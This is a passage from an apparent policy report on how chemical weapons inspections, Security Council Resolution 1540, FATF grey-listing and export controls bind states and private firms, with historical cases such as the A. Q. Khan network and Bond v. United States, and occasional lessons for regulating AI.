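Because the plant makes more than 10 tonnes, the OPCW can put it on the year's inspection plan. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice, and its officials escort the inspectors. After the plant's managers explain the process and the safety rules, the team tours the site and compares production, stock and sales records with the declaration. It also looks for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals and may take samples. The visit can last up to 96 hours, compared with a normal limit of 24 hours for plants in the two lower categories. The company can limit the inspectors' access to its trade secrets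 as long as they can still check the declaration. Obstructing the inspectors is an offence in Britain.

The OPCW made five routine inspections in Britain in 2025. Three were at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples at one of them. The other two were at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that none left an unresolved issue. Britain requires a licence to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals, with some exemptions. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes.

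National law can also weaken the inspections. The American implementing act of 1998 contains two exceptions that are not in the Convention. It lets the president refuse any inspection on national security grounds, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad.

A larger gap in the system is that states declare the production, imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals, but not who buys them at home. A sect that bought phosphorus trichloride from a domestic supplier, as Aum did, would appear in no declaration, and it would be unlikely to declare its own sarin plant. Any party to the Convention can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years. In practice, national police have to find secret private laboratories, and they need the criminal law that Japan lacked in 1994.

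### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

In the 1980s Western companies, many of them West German, sold Iraq ingredients and equipment for the chemical weapons it used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The scandal damaged the whole industry, and its trade associations wanted to distance commercial chemistry from chemical warfare. They also expected governments to regulate them anyway, and preferred one set of international rules to a different set in every export market.

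The American trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators for years, and companies in several countries opened their plants for trial inspections. In return, they got terms they could accept. The thresholds exempt most small users, the annex caps the number of visits, and inspectors have to protect confidential information. An inspector can also count tonnes of a well-known product without learning much about how the plant makes it, so chemical companies had less reason to fear losing trade secrets than the drug companies that opposed the biological protocol.

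Trade restrictions gave companies another reason to lobby for ratification. A party to the Convention may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to a non-party country, and since April 2000 it may not trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with one. It may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party country only if that country's government certifies that the use is peaceful. Parties must enforce these rules on their companies through criminal law, so a company in a non-party country loses customers. When the US Senate debated ratification, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

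It is hard to say how many governments the trade rules persuaded to join, because most had other reasons. One was the OPCW's help with peaceful chemistry, which *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats as an incentive that an AI agreement could copy. Four states remain outside the convention despite the trade rules. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. For at least Egypt, North Korea and Israel, the reasons are mainly military. A trade penalty probably works best on a country whose companies export a lot and whose army does not want the weapon.

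### The action plan of 2003

Six years after the Convention took effect, only 51 of its 154 parties had laws covering all the areas that the OPCW considered essential. In October 2003 the parties adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), which gave the remaining parties until November 2005 to pass the necessary laws. India and Iran had threatened to block the plan, according to an American diplomatic cable that Scoop published. The cable says one of the disputed points was the statement that it is "imperative" for states to meet their obligations, which stayed in the final text.

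OPCW staff and other governments helped with drafting, trained officials and visited capitals. The OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) shows that by October 2005, a few weeks before the deadline, eight more parties had complete laws. But 20 more states had joined the Convention, so the share of parties with complete laws had barely changed.

| Date | Parties | Parties with complete laws | Share |
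|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 154 | 51 | 33% |
| October 2005 | 174 | 59 | 34% |
| September 2008 | 184 | 82 | 45% |
| 2021 | 193 | 118 | 61% |
| July 2025 | 193 | 130 | 67% |

Most of the governments that missed the deadline did so because of practical obstacles, not a refusal to act. Some had nobody with the experience to draft the law, and others had drafters who were busy with other bills. Elections and changes of government forced some to restart their drafts, and a few countries were at war. By October 2005, 92 parties had sent the OPCW 152 drafts for comment.

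Many of those drafts later became law. The 2008 figure comes from the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Thirteenth Session* (2008) and the 2021 figure from the OPCW (2021). The parties replaced the criteria for a complete law in 2013, so the last two rows of the table are not strictly comparable with the first three. Security Council Resolution 1540 also deserves some of the credit, because it separately required every state to pass similar laws from April 2004. Still, the plan gave each government a named task, a date and someone to call for help, and the biological treaty offered much less of this. In 2008 two-thirds of the chemical treaty's parties had penalties for breaking its central prohibitions, compared with about a quarter of the states in VERTIC's 2012 survey of biological weapons laws, a wide gap even though the two counts measure different things.

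The remaining states are making slow progress. In 2025, 36 parties had incomplete laws and 27 had reported none. Of those 27, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had at some point told the OPCW they had a draft, but only nine answered its request for an update that year. Some drafts have been stalled for years. The figures also rely on governments' own reports, and the OPCW found that some states reported less complete laws in their latest answers than in earlier ones.

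The parties could in principle restrict the rights of a state that fails to legislate. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but that was for using chemical weapons and hiding part of its programme. Pressure on states without implementing laws has taken the form of letters, such as those the chair of the OPCW's Executive Council sent to eight governments in July 2008.

### Inspections and prosecutions in practice

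The OPCW reports that it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 plants, 10 Schedule 3 plants and 130 plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Several thousand plants worldwide are open to inspection, so most are not inspected in a given year. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its Director-General warned in March that it might not complete the 2026 plan because of travel costs and worsening security.

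Lack of money has since become the more urgent problem. In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). She said part of its work would stop from 1 December, according to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026).

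Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong inspection powers were vital to the chemical and nuclear treaties, and that the biological treaty suffered from having none. Inspections under the chemical treaty make it riskier for a government to hide weapons production in a declared commercial plant. They are weaker evidence that international inspectors can find private offenders, because routine visits go only to sites that a state has already declared.

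Prosecutions of individuals appear to be rare. Britain used its act in 2010 against Ian Davison, a neo-Nazi who had made ricin at home. He received ten years in prison. In 2015 a court gave eight years to Mohammed Ali, who had tried to buy ricin online from an undercover American agent. In the Netherlands, prosecutors had to use a different law against the businessman Frans van Anraat because he had sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, before the Convention existed. A court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. American prosecutors had brought only a handful of cases under the 1998 act when one reached the Supreme Court.

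### *Bond v. United States*

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought another toxic chemical, potassium dichromate, online. Over several months she spread them on her friend's car door, letterbox and front doorknob at least 24 times. The friend noticed the powder almost every time, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. The local police did little, but postal inspectors installed cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon.

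The 1998 act copies the Convention's definition almost word for word. Both of Bond's chemicals can kill in high enough doses, and her purpose was not peaceful, so on a literal reading she had used a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty on condition that she could appeal, and received six years in prison.

Her lawyers argued that the US Constitution leaves ordinary assaults to the individual states, and that the federal government cannot gain power over them by signing a treaty. The main precedent was against her. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had held that Congress could not do so without a treaty.

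All nine justices sided with Bond in June 2014, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, avoided the constitutional question. He held that courts should not read a federal statute to cover purely local crimes unless Congress has clearly said so. He reasoned that the act's definition of a chemical weapon was so broad that it could cover household detergent and stain remover, and that people would not ordinarily say Bond had used a chemical weapon. The other three, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought that the act plainly covered her conduct and that the Constitution did not allow Congress to punish it this way.

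The ruling left *Missouri v. Holland* in place, so Congress can still pass laws to carry out treaties. But it put American law at odds with the OPCW's reading of the Convention. Under the Director-General's 2026 account, Bond's attacks would count as use of a chemical weapon. This does not necessarily put the United States in breach, since Pennsylvania could have prosecuted her for assault. Roberts noted that Congress can leave local crimes to the states even when a treaty covers them. State law is a less certain substitute when someone has made or stored a poison but has not attacked anyone.

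Prosecutors also have to guess which cases the act now covers. The Court accepted that it covers terrorist plots and substances that could seriously harm many people, but gave no test for cases that fall between those and the one it was deciding. Later courts have not extended the ruling far. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Cheng Le, a New York man who had tried to buy ricin online, under the corresponding statute on biological weapons.

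Other federations divide these powers differently. Australia's parliament can legislate to carry out a treaty on almost any subject. Canada's parliament gains no extra power from a treaty, but criminal law is already a federal matter there.

An American statute banning certain AI systems would probably be easier to defend under the Constitution than the charge against Bond. Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty, and training and selling large AI models is plainly commerce. In Bond's case, the government had given up the commerce argument in the lower courts. But if Congress copied a broad treaty phrase such as "systems that can replicate themselves", a judge might refuse to apply it to a student's experiment, and developers would not know how large a project had to be before the law covered it. Congress could avoid much of this problem by defining the prohibited systems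 itself and saying expressly whether the ban covers small, local projects.

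## Security Council Resolution 1540: a duty on every state to control private actors

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw private work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whatever treaties it has signed. Two months earlier, a Pakistani scientist had confessed to selling nuclear technology through a network of private companies. The biological and chemical weapons treaties have clauses on domestic law, but they bind only the states that join them. The main nuclear treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), bars all its parties except five recognised nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it does not require any party to make it a crime for a private firm to help build one.

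### A. Q. Khan's private suppliers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the part that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then he was running Pakistan's enrichment laboratory and buying parts for it from European firms. Some of the same suppliers later helped him sell the technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya.

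Libya placed the largest order, for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The network divided the work among workshops in several countries, so most of them handled only a few components. Khan's associate in Dubai, the Sri Lankan businessman B. S. A. Tahir, hired a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, to machine aluminium parts. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised that work. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electrical equipment, and a South African firm built the pipework that feeds gas into the centrifuges and draws it out. Traders in Dubai received many of the goods and sent them on with paperwork that hid the real customer.

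In October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, diverted to Taranto, Italy, at the request of Western governments. Inspectors found five containers of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. He said he had acted without the government's permission, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

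Whether the suppliers had broken the law depended on where they worked.

| Country | Supplier's part in the Libyan order | Relevant law at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Scomi machined about 25,000 parts | No comprehensive law on exporting dual-use goods until 2010 | Police found no offence by the company; the government detained Tahir without trial until 2008 |
| South Africa | An engineering firm built the pipework | A 1993 act on weapons of mass destruction, and nuclear energy law | Two men pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences |
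| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, an engineer, brokered equipment | Laws on weapons and foreign trade | The first trial collapsed in 2006; a second court gave him five and a half years in 2008 |
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner, his brother and their father supplied parts and expertise | A law on war materiel | A court convicted all three in 2012, but none had to return to prison |

Scomi said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian law did not require a licence to export them, so no official had to ask who the customer was. The United Arab Emirates, where Dubai is, had no comprehensive export control law until 2007. New statutes could fix those gaps, but they would not have solved the problem in Switzerland, where in 2007 the government destroyed much of the evidence against the Tinners, who had also worked for American intelligence. The destroyed evidence included designs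 for a nuclear weapon.

The campaign for a resolution began before the Khan disclosures. President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for one on 23 September 2003, before the *BBC China* reached Taranto, and the original concern was terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes that the Khan affair widened the agenda from private groups that might buy weapons of mass destruction to private businesses that might supply them. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a broader worry that proliferation was being privatised, with manufacturers, shippers and brokers increasingly serving governments that wanted these weapons. A resolution about terrorists alone would not have covered Scomi or the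 Dubai traders, who wanted money and whose customer was a state.

### What paragraphs 1 to 3 require

The first three of the twelve numbered paragraphs in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) begin with "decides", which means they can bind UN members. A paragraph that "calls upon" members to do something is a recommendation.

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Ahlström reads this as covering money, goods and technology as well as finished weapons. The paragraph restricts only what governments themselves do.

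Paragraph 2 requires every state to "adopt and enforce" laws that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of those things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who assists or finances the work. The paragraph applies to every motive, though it mentions terrorist purposes "in particular". When some governments later reported that their new anti-terrorism laws satisfied this duty, the committee that monitors the resolution warned them that the duty was wider.

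Paragraph 3 is the most demanding. It covers the weapons and "related materials", which include equipment and technology that could be used to make them. Each state must account for these items, secure them during production, use, storage and transport, and protect them physically. It must police its borders against smuggling and illegal brokering. It must control exports, re-exports and goods passing through its ports, as well as the financing and transport of those shipments. It must also check end users and penalise violations.

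Most of the Khan network's daily business would fall under paragraph 3 rather than paragraph 2, because it involved parts such as machined aluminium tubes rather than nuclear weapons themselves. If Malaysia had been applying paragraph 3 properly in 2002, Scomi would probably have needed an export licence. Officials decide on such licences under export control law, which Resolution 1540 requires states to have but does not describe.

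Resolution 1540 leaves out many details. It defines related materials by reference to "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" without naming any, and it only recommends national control lists. States' laws must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution gives no criteria for either word, so Ahlström concludes that each state essentially decides for itself. The Council published no drafting records that might settle a dispute over the meaning. It gave states six months to report on what they had done or planned to do, but set no deadline for passing a law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't set a date either, but its parties later agreed on one.

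### How the resolution binds states outside the treaties

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it take binding measures once it has identified a threat to peace. The resolution opens by describing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such a threat. Such a resolution needs at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The other 176 UN members at the time had no vote.

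Israel is outside the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention and has not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Resolution 1540 still requires the government to prohibit private people and companies in Israel from making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The same is true of Egypt for chemical weapons, and of India and Pakistan for nuclear weapons. The resolution does not require these states to give up their own weapons, because it regulates what governments allow others to do.

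Resolution 1540 is also harder to leave than the NPT. A party to the NPT can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The resolution has no withdrawal clause, so a state that wanted to leave would have to persuade the Council to repeal it, and any permanent member could veto the repeal.

Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution changes the rights and duties of parties to the three main weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectors. Without this paragraph, the resolution might have overridden those treaties, because the UN Charter gives members' obligations under it priority over their other treaties.

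As with the biological and chemical treaties, only a national law can make Scomi's directors liable, and the resolution obliges Malaysia to pass one.

### Whether a government licence takes a company outside the resolution

The resolution defines a non-State actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This definition seems to allow a government to exempt a company by licensing it.

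The resolution had to exempt some private actors, because private contractors assemble American nuclear warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas, and the United States would otherwise have had to outlaw its own suppliers. These contractors work for the government, but a pharmaceutical company with a permit to keep anthrax does not. Whether the company acts under the state's "lawful authority" depends on whether that phrase covers anyone with the state's permission or only those acting on its behalf. The difference rarely matters in practice, because anthrax kept to make vaccines is not a weapon, so holding it breaks no rule on either reading.

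The answer would matter if a government licensed a private company to build an actual weapon. If permission is enough, the company stops being a non-State actor for that project and paragraph 2 no longer covers it. A government that is party to the biological or chemical weapons treaty would still be violating that treaty, and one could argue that authority given in breach of it is not lawful. But the resolution does not specify whether "lawful" refers to national or international law, and a state outside the treaties has not accepted their prohibitions.

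A company licensed to make a pesticide is a non-State actor when it secretly makes a nerve agent, because its licence does not authorise that. A government employee can also be a non-State actor. Khan ran a state laboratory, but if Pakistan's account is true, he sold its technology without authority and so fits the resolution's definition. Pakistan might still be responsible for the sale. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an official's conduct counts as the state's if he acts in his official capacity, even when he exceeds his authority or disobeys orders.

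Paragraph 3 still covers licensed companies because it is not limited to non-State actors. Their government must require them to account for and guard dangerous materials, and to obtain approval for exports. But proposals to extend the resolution's model to AI would have to deal with the exemption, because if a red line used the same definition, a government could authorise a favoured laboratory to cross it.

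### What the 1540 Committee counts

The 1540 Committee monitors the resolution and includes all fifteen members of the Security Council. The Council set it up for two years and has since extended its mandate until 2032.

Only 59 of the 191 UN members met the first reporting deadline, in October 2004. By April 2006, 62 had still not reported. More than half of those were in Africa and many others were small Pacific states, although the countries that had reported accounted for most of the trade in sensitive goods. Among the 129 that had reported, 80 had some export controls on weapons-related items and 69 had penalties for breaking them. Only 16 controlled the financing of such exports and nine controlled transport services, though the Khan network had depended on both. Many governments simply listed laws they had passed years earlier to implement the weapons treaties.

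The Council responded in Resolution 1673 by repeating the original demands and asking for the missing reports "without delay". Ahlström notes that the resolution's binding decisions addressed the Council's own committee, not the states that had failed to report.

By the committee's last full review, in 2022, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report, and the number was the same in March 2026. The committee's experts use these reports, along with published laws and other official information, to fill in a table for each country, called a matrix. The matrix lists measures a state might have, such as a penalty for possessing a biological weapon or a licensing system for exporting nuclear equipment.

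For the 2022 review, the committee calculated the share of possible measures that it had recorded. The share was 79% for paragraph 1, on supporting non-State actors, and 77% for the prohibitions in paragraph 2. It was 51% for border and export controls and 40% for accounting for dangerous materials and protecting them. The duties with lower shares cost the most because they require inspectors, customs officers and equipment, while a parliament can pass a prohibition quickly.

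Overall, 56% of the fields were filled, about six percentage points more than in 2016. The Stimson Center cautions that the figure shows only how much of the matrix is full. Like the counts of biological weapons laws, it does not show how well the measures work. The percentages also give the same weight to a state with no chemical industry as to one with thousands of plants. An empty field may mean that the state has no such law or that the experts have not found it.

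The resolution's effect is therefore hard to judge. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, the United Arab Emirates followed in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. The Khan affair had embarrassed all three, and all three were under American pressure. Malaysia's parliament approved its law days before a nuclear security summit in Washington. The resolution gave officials a legal reason to act and a description of what their laws were missing. They might have acted without it, but probably later and less uniformly.

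The committee can do little about the states that lag behind. According to the Stimson Center, its group of experts has no agreed mandate to approach a government uninvited or to advise it on which duties to tackle first. Countries that want help with drafting or training can ask the committee to find a donor, though the matching system works poorly. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a point of contact. When researchers wrote to 105 points of contact in 2020, 34 replied, and many of those had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their role.

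Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for states that do not comply. In the debate before its adoption, Britain's ambassador assured other governments that the resolution did not authorise enforcement action, which would need a new Council decision. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a country merely for failing to pass the required laws.

### Vacancies and a missing chair in 2026

The committee is short of experts as it prepares for its next comprehensive review, due by December 2027. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, found in March that only six of the nine expert posts were filled. It also describes a dispute over what the experts may do. All fifteen committee members must approve each of the experts' proposals, so any member can block one by objecting. The United States wants less of this oversight,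 while Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

The committee also began 2026 without a chair because of a dispute over a different committee. Council members negotiate the leadership of all their committees as a package. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025, together with the committee that oversees them. China and Russia regard those sanctions as expired and refuse to include that committee in the package. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the country holding the Council's monthly presidency has meanwhile carried out the chairs' most urgent tasks. Some members apparently prefer to keep this work to a minimum, because normal business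 would reduce the pressure to reach a deal.

The previous year's appointments had also come late, on 29 May. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that on 19 August 2026 the Council's ten elected members and the five due to join it complained that the 2026 delay was the longest in the Council's history.

The 1540 Committee has continued some of its work. In December 2025 it adopted a plan for the 2027 review, and in February Britain submitted its annual programme. But a temporary president has little time to press governments that have not reported, or to settle the dispute over the experts before the review.

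### The objection that the Council was legislating for the world

Before 2001, the Council mostly used its binding powers against particular threats, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September, instead required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 was the second such general law in three years. The five permanent members had negotiated the draft among themselves for months before other governments could discuss it.

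*UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists at least 48 states that spoke in the Council's open debate on 22 April 2004. Ahlström reports that a majority agreed with the aim, but a majority also had reservations about the method. India said the Council was taking on "new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community". It objected that the Council would both define the rules and monitor them, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". India had stayed out of the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it did not want the Council to impose the same obligations.

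Several governments also objected on constitutional grounds. When a state negotiates a treaty, its parliament can normally examine the text before the state is bound. Resolution 1540 required parliaments to pass laws even though they had not voted on the resolution, and neither had most of their governments. Other critics pointed out that the permanent members were imposing controls on everyone else while keeping their own nuclear weapons. The resolution calls for full implementation of the treaties against proliferation but has no binding provision on disarmament. Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa were still making this point at a Council debate in 2007.

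Supporters answered that terrorists could take advantage of any country without laws against proliferation, and that a new treaty would take years to negotiate and would still not bind states that refused to sign. Amending the existing treaties would have been no quicker. As concessions, the sponsors dropped an American proposal to authorise the seizure of weapons cargoes at sea and let each state choose the form of its laws.

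The legal case for the resolution is fairly strong. Article 39 of the Charter lets the Council identify "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from one place or event. Article 41 gives a non-exhaustive list of measures short of force, such as trade embargoes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on the list being non-exhaustive in 1995, when it held that the Council could lawfully create a criminal court, a power the Charter does not mention. However, the Charter gives the Council only a limited role in general arms regulation, and the International Court of Justice said in the *Nicaragua* case that states are bound only by limits on armaments that they have accepted. Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes the resolution clearly unlawful. A defender could add that every UN member accepted the Council's powers when it joined.

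Whether the Council should legislate is a separate question from whether it legally may. Ahlström suggests judging a disputed resolution partly by how many states carry it out, and in 2006 about a third had not even sent a report. Some may have been protesting, but many lacked the staff, and the fact that nearly all states have reported since then suggests that capacity was the larger problem. No state now openly refuses to be bound. The resolution passed unanimously, with the support of Pakistan, an elected Council member in 2004 that had shared India's doubts about the Council's right to legislate.

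The Council has passed few such laws since. Each one requires the five permanent members to agree that a danger is serious and that the rule will not restrict their own programmes. The 2004 rule exempted their arsenals because it covered only non-State actors. The leading private AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, so a similar rule for AI would restrict companies that two permanent members regard as national assets.

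### Ratings and lists at the Financial Action Task Force

Governments face a similar problem with private banks, which can move criminals' money across borders that police cannot easily cross. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards for controlling banks. It has no treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are not binding. Its members are two regional organisations and 38 countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership is suspended. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards through nine affiliated regional bodies.

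The Recommendations require governments to make banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Similar duties apply to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants in some of their work. Countries must also freeze the assets of people and companies under certain UN sanctions on weapons programmes, so the FATF's work overlaps a little with Resolution 1540.

Unlike the 1540 Committee, the FATF and its affiliates examine whether the laws work. A team of experts from other countries reads the statutes, visits for about two weeks and interviews officials, police and private firms. The team rates the country's compliance with each Recommendation and separately rates eleven practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether banks understand their risks. A state that has copied a model law but never used it will score well on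 compliance but badly on outcomes.

Countries with poor results normally have a year to improve. If they do not, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and places the country on its grey list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. It reviews progress and updates the list three times a year, and it removes a country once an on-site visit confirms that the reforms are in place. The countries with the most serious failings, such as North Korea and Iran, are on a separate blacklist. The FATF asks its members to make their banks take special care when dealing with these countries and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures. Many banks also run extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country. The FATF does not ask for this, but the banks' own regulators may punish them for missing something.

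Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the cost of grey-listing in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They compared 89 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other economic influences to control for. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all declined.

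That is a very large effect, and the list may not cause all of it. The FATF does not choose countries at random, and a government that neglects financial crime may also be deterring investors in other ways. In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two results measure different things, but both suggest that a country loses some foreign business when it is listed.

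Governments behave as though being on the grey list matters. Pakistan was on it from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 action items to leave. Its parliament passed more than a dozen laws in 2020 alone, some over strong opposition. The United Arab Emirates, Turkey and South Africa, whose traders and workshops had also served Khan's network, were later listed too, and left after reforms. Their listings concerned money laundering and terrorist financing, not the nuclear sales.

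How much the penalty hurts a country depends on how much it needs foreign banks. North Korea has been on the blacklist for years and still finances its weapons programme, partly by stealing digital currency. Governments can also add laws and prosecutions before an evaluation and let them lapse afterwards, though evaluators may notice on the next round of visits.

Critics of the FATF object, much as India did about the Security Council, that a small group of mostly wealthy states judges countries that are not represented in it. In its first round of blacklisting, in 2000 and 2001, the FATF named 23 countries and territories, none of which was then a member. Many were small islands, while large financial centres such as London and New York, which also handle a great deal of dirty money, were not listed. The FATF has since listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa,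 but never the United States, even though evaluators in 2016 gave it the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership.

Listing also hurts people who have nothing to do with financial crime. Banks may close charities' accounts or stop handling small transfers from migrant workers, because checking these customers costs more than the banks earn from them. Some governments have used the FATF's rule on the abuse of non-profit organisations as an excuse to restrict their critics, and the FATF rewrote the rule in 2023 to discourage this. In October 2024 it also changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review, to concentrate on its members, high-income countries, and countries with larger financial sectors. It now mostly leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.

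Politics can also influence the FATF's decisions, because member governments make them. India, which joined in 2010, pressed for action against Pakistan over the financing of militant groups. In 2021 its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan's government cited the remark as proof that the process was political, although the FATF's evaluators had documented real failures, many of which Pakistan later corrected.

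## Export controls: shared lists enforced by licensing companies

Resolution 1540 obliges every state to control exports but does not specify which goods. Many governments take their lists of controlled goods from four informal groups of supplier countries. A company can normally make a controlled item and sell it at home, but it needs its government's permission to send the item abroad, and the government can refuse.

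| Regime | Since | Members | What its lists cover | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 states | Nuclear materials and equipment, and dual-use goods for making them | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the EU | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Not a member | Not a member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Missiles, drones and their parts | Member | Not a member |
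| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Conventional arms, and dual-use goods including electronics and software | Member | Not a member |

None of the four rests on a treaty. Members adopt the lists by consensus, and the WTO describes Wassenaar's decisions as politically binding, so a member can ignore one without violating international law. Wassenaar succeeded CoCom, a Cold War committee in which Western allies could veto each other's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members have no such veto, and each government alone decides whether to allow an export, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*.

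Wassenaar's members revise the lists every year, usually in December, and then change their national rules to match. The EU does this by amending one annex that applies in every member state. National law determines how strict an entry is in practice. For example, Wassenaar members promised "extreme vigilance" over a short list of very sensitive items, and the United States responded by removing most of its licence exemptions for them, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived American guide.

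### One instrument, from the list to a prison sentence

A pressure transducer is a gauge that turns pressure into an electrical signal. Chip factories use them, and uranium enrichment plants use them to measure the pressure of a very corrosive gas. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list covers transducers that meet a set standard of accuracy and have sensing parts made of materials that resist the gas, such as nickel or aluminium. These criteria exclude most ordinary gauges.

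The United States and the EU have copied the entry into their own control lists under the same number, 2B230. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most American dual-use controls. An American company that wants to sell a listed transducer to a factory in China must apply to BIS for a licence and name the buyer, the final user and the intended use. Officials from the departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. They can check the customer against intelligence reports, send someone to visit the site, refuse the sale, or forbid the customer to resell the goods.

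MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, makes such transducers. From 2007, Qiang Hu, a sales manager at its Shanghai subsidiary, and his associates obtained licences in the names of front companies and of genuine customers who were not the buyers. They diverted thousands of transducers, worth more than $6.5 million. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, supplied hundreds of MKS transducers to an Iranian company that bought parts for the country's enrichment programme.

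American courts sentenced Hu to 34 months in prison in 2014 and Cheng to nine years in 2016. Prosecutors did not charge MKS. Police could arrest the two men only because they had left China, Hu to visit Massachusetts and Cheng to visit London. Licensing officials had asked the right questions about each sale but believed the false answers they received.

An American exporter who deliberately breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also fine a company without proving intent, or bar it from receiving American goods. In April 2018 it barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and paid $1 billion to have the bar lifted.

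### Controls on items that are on no list

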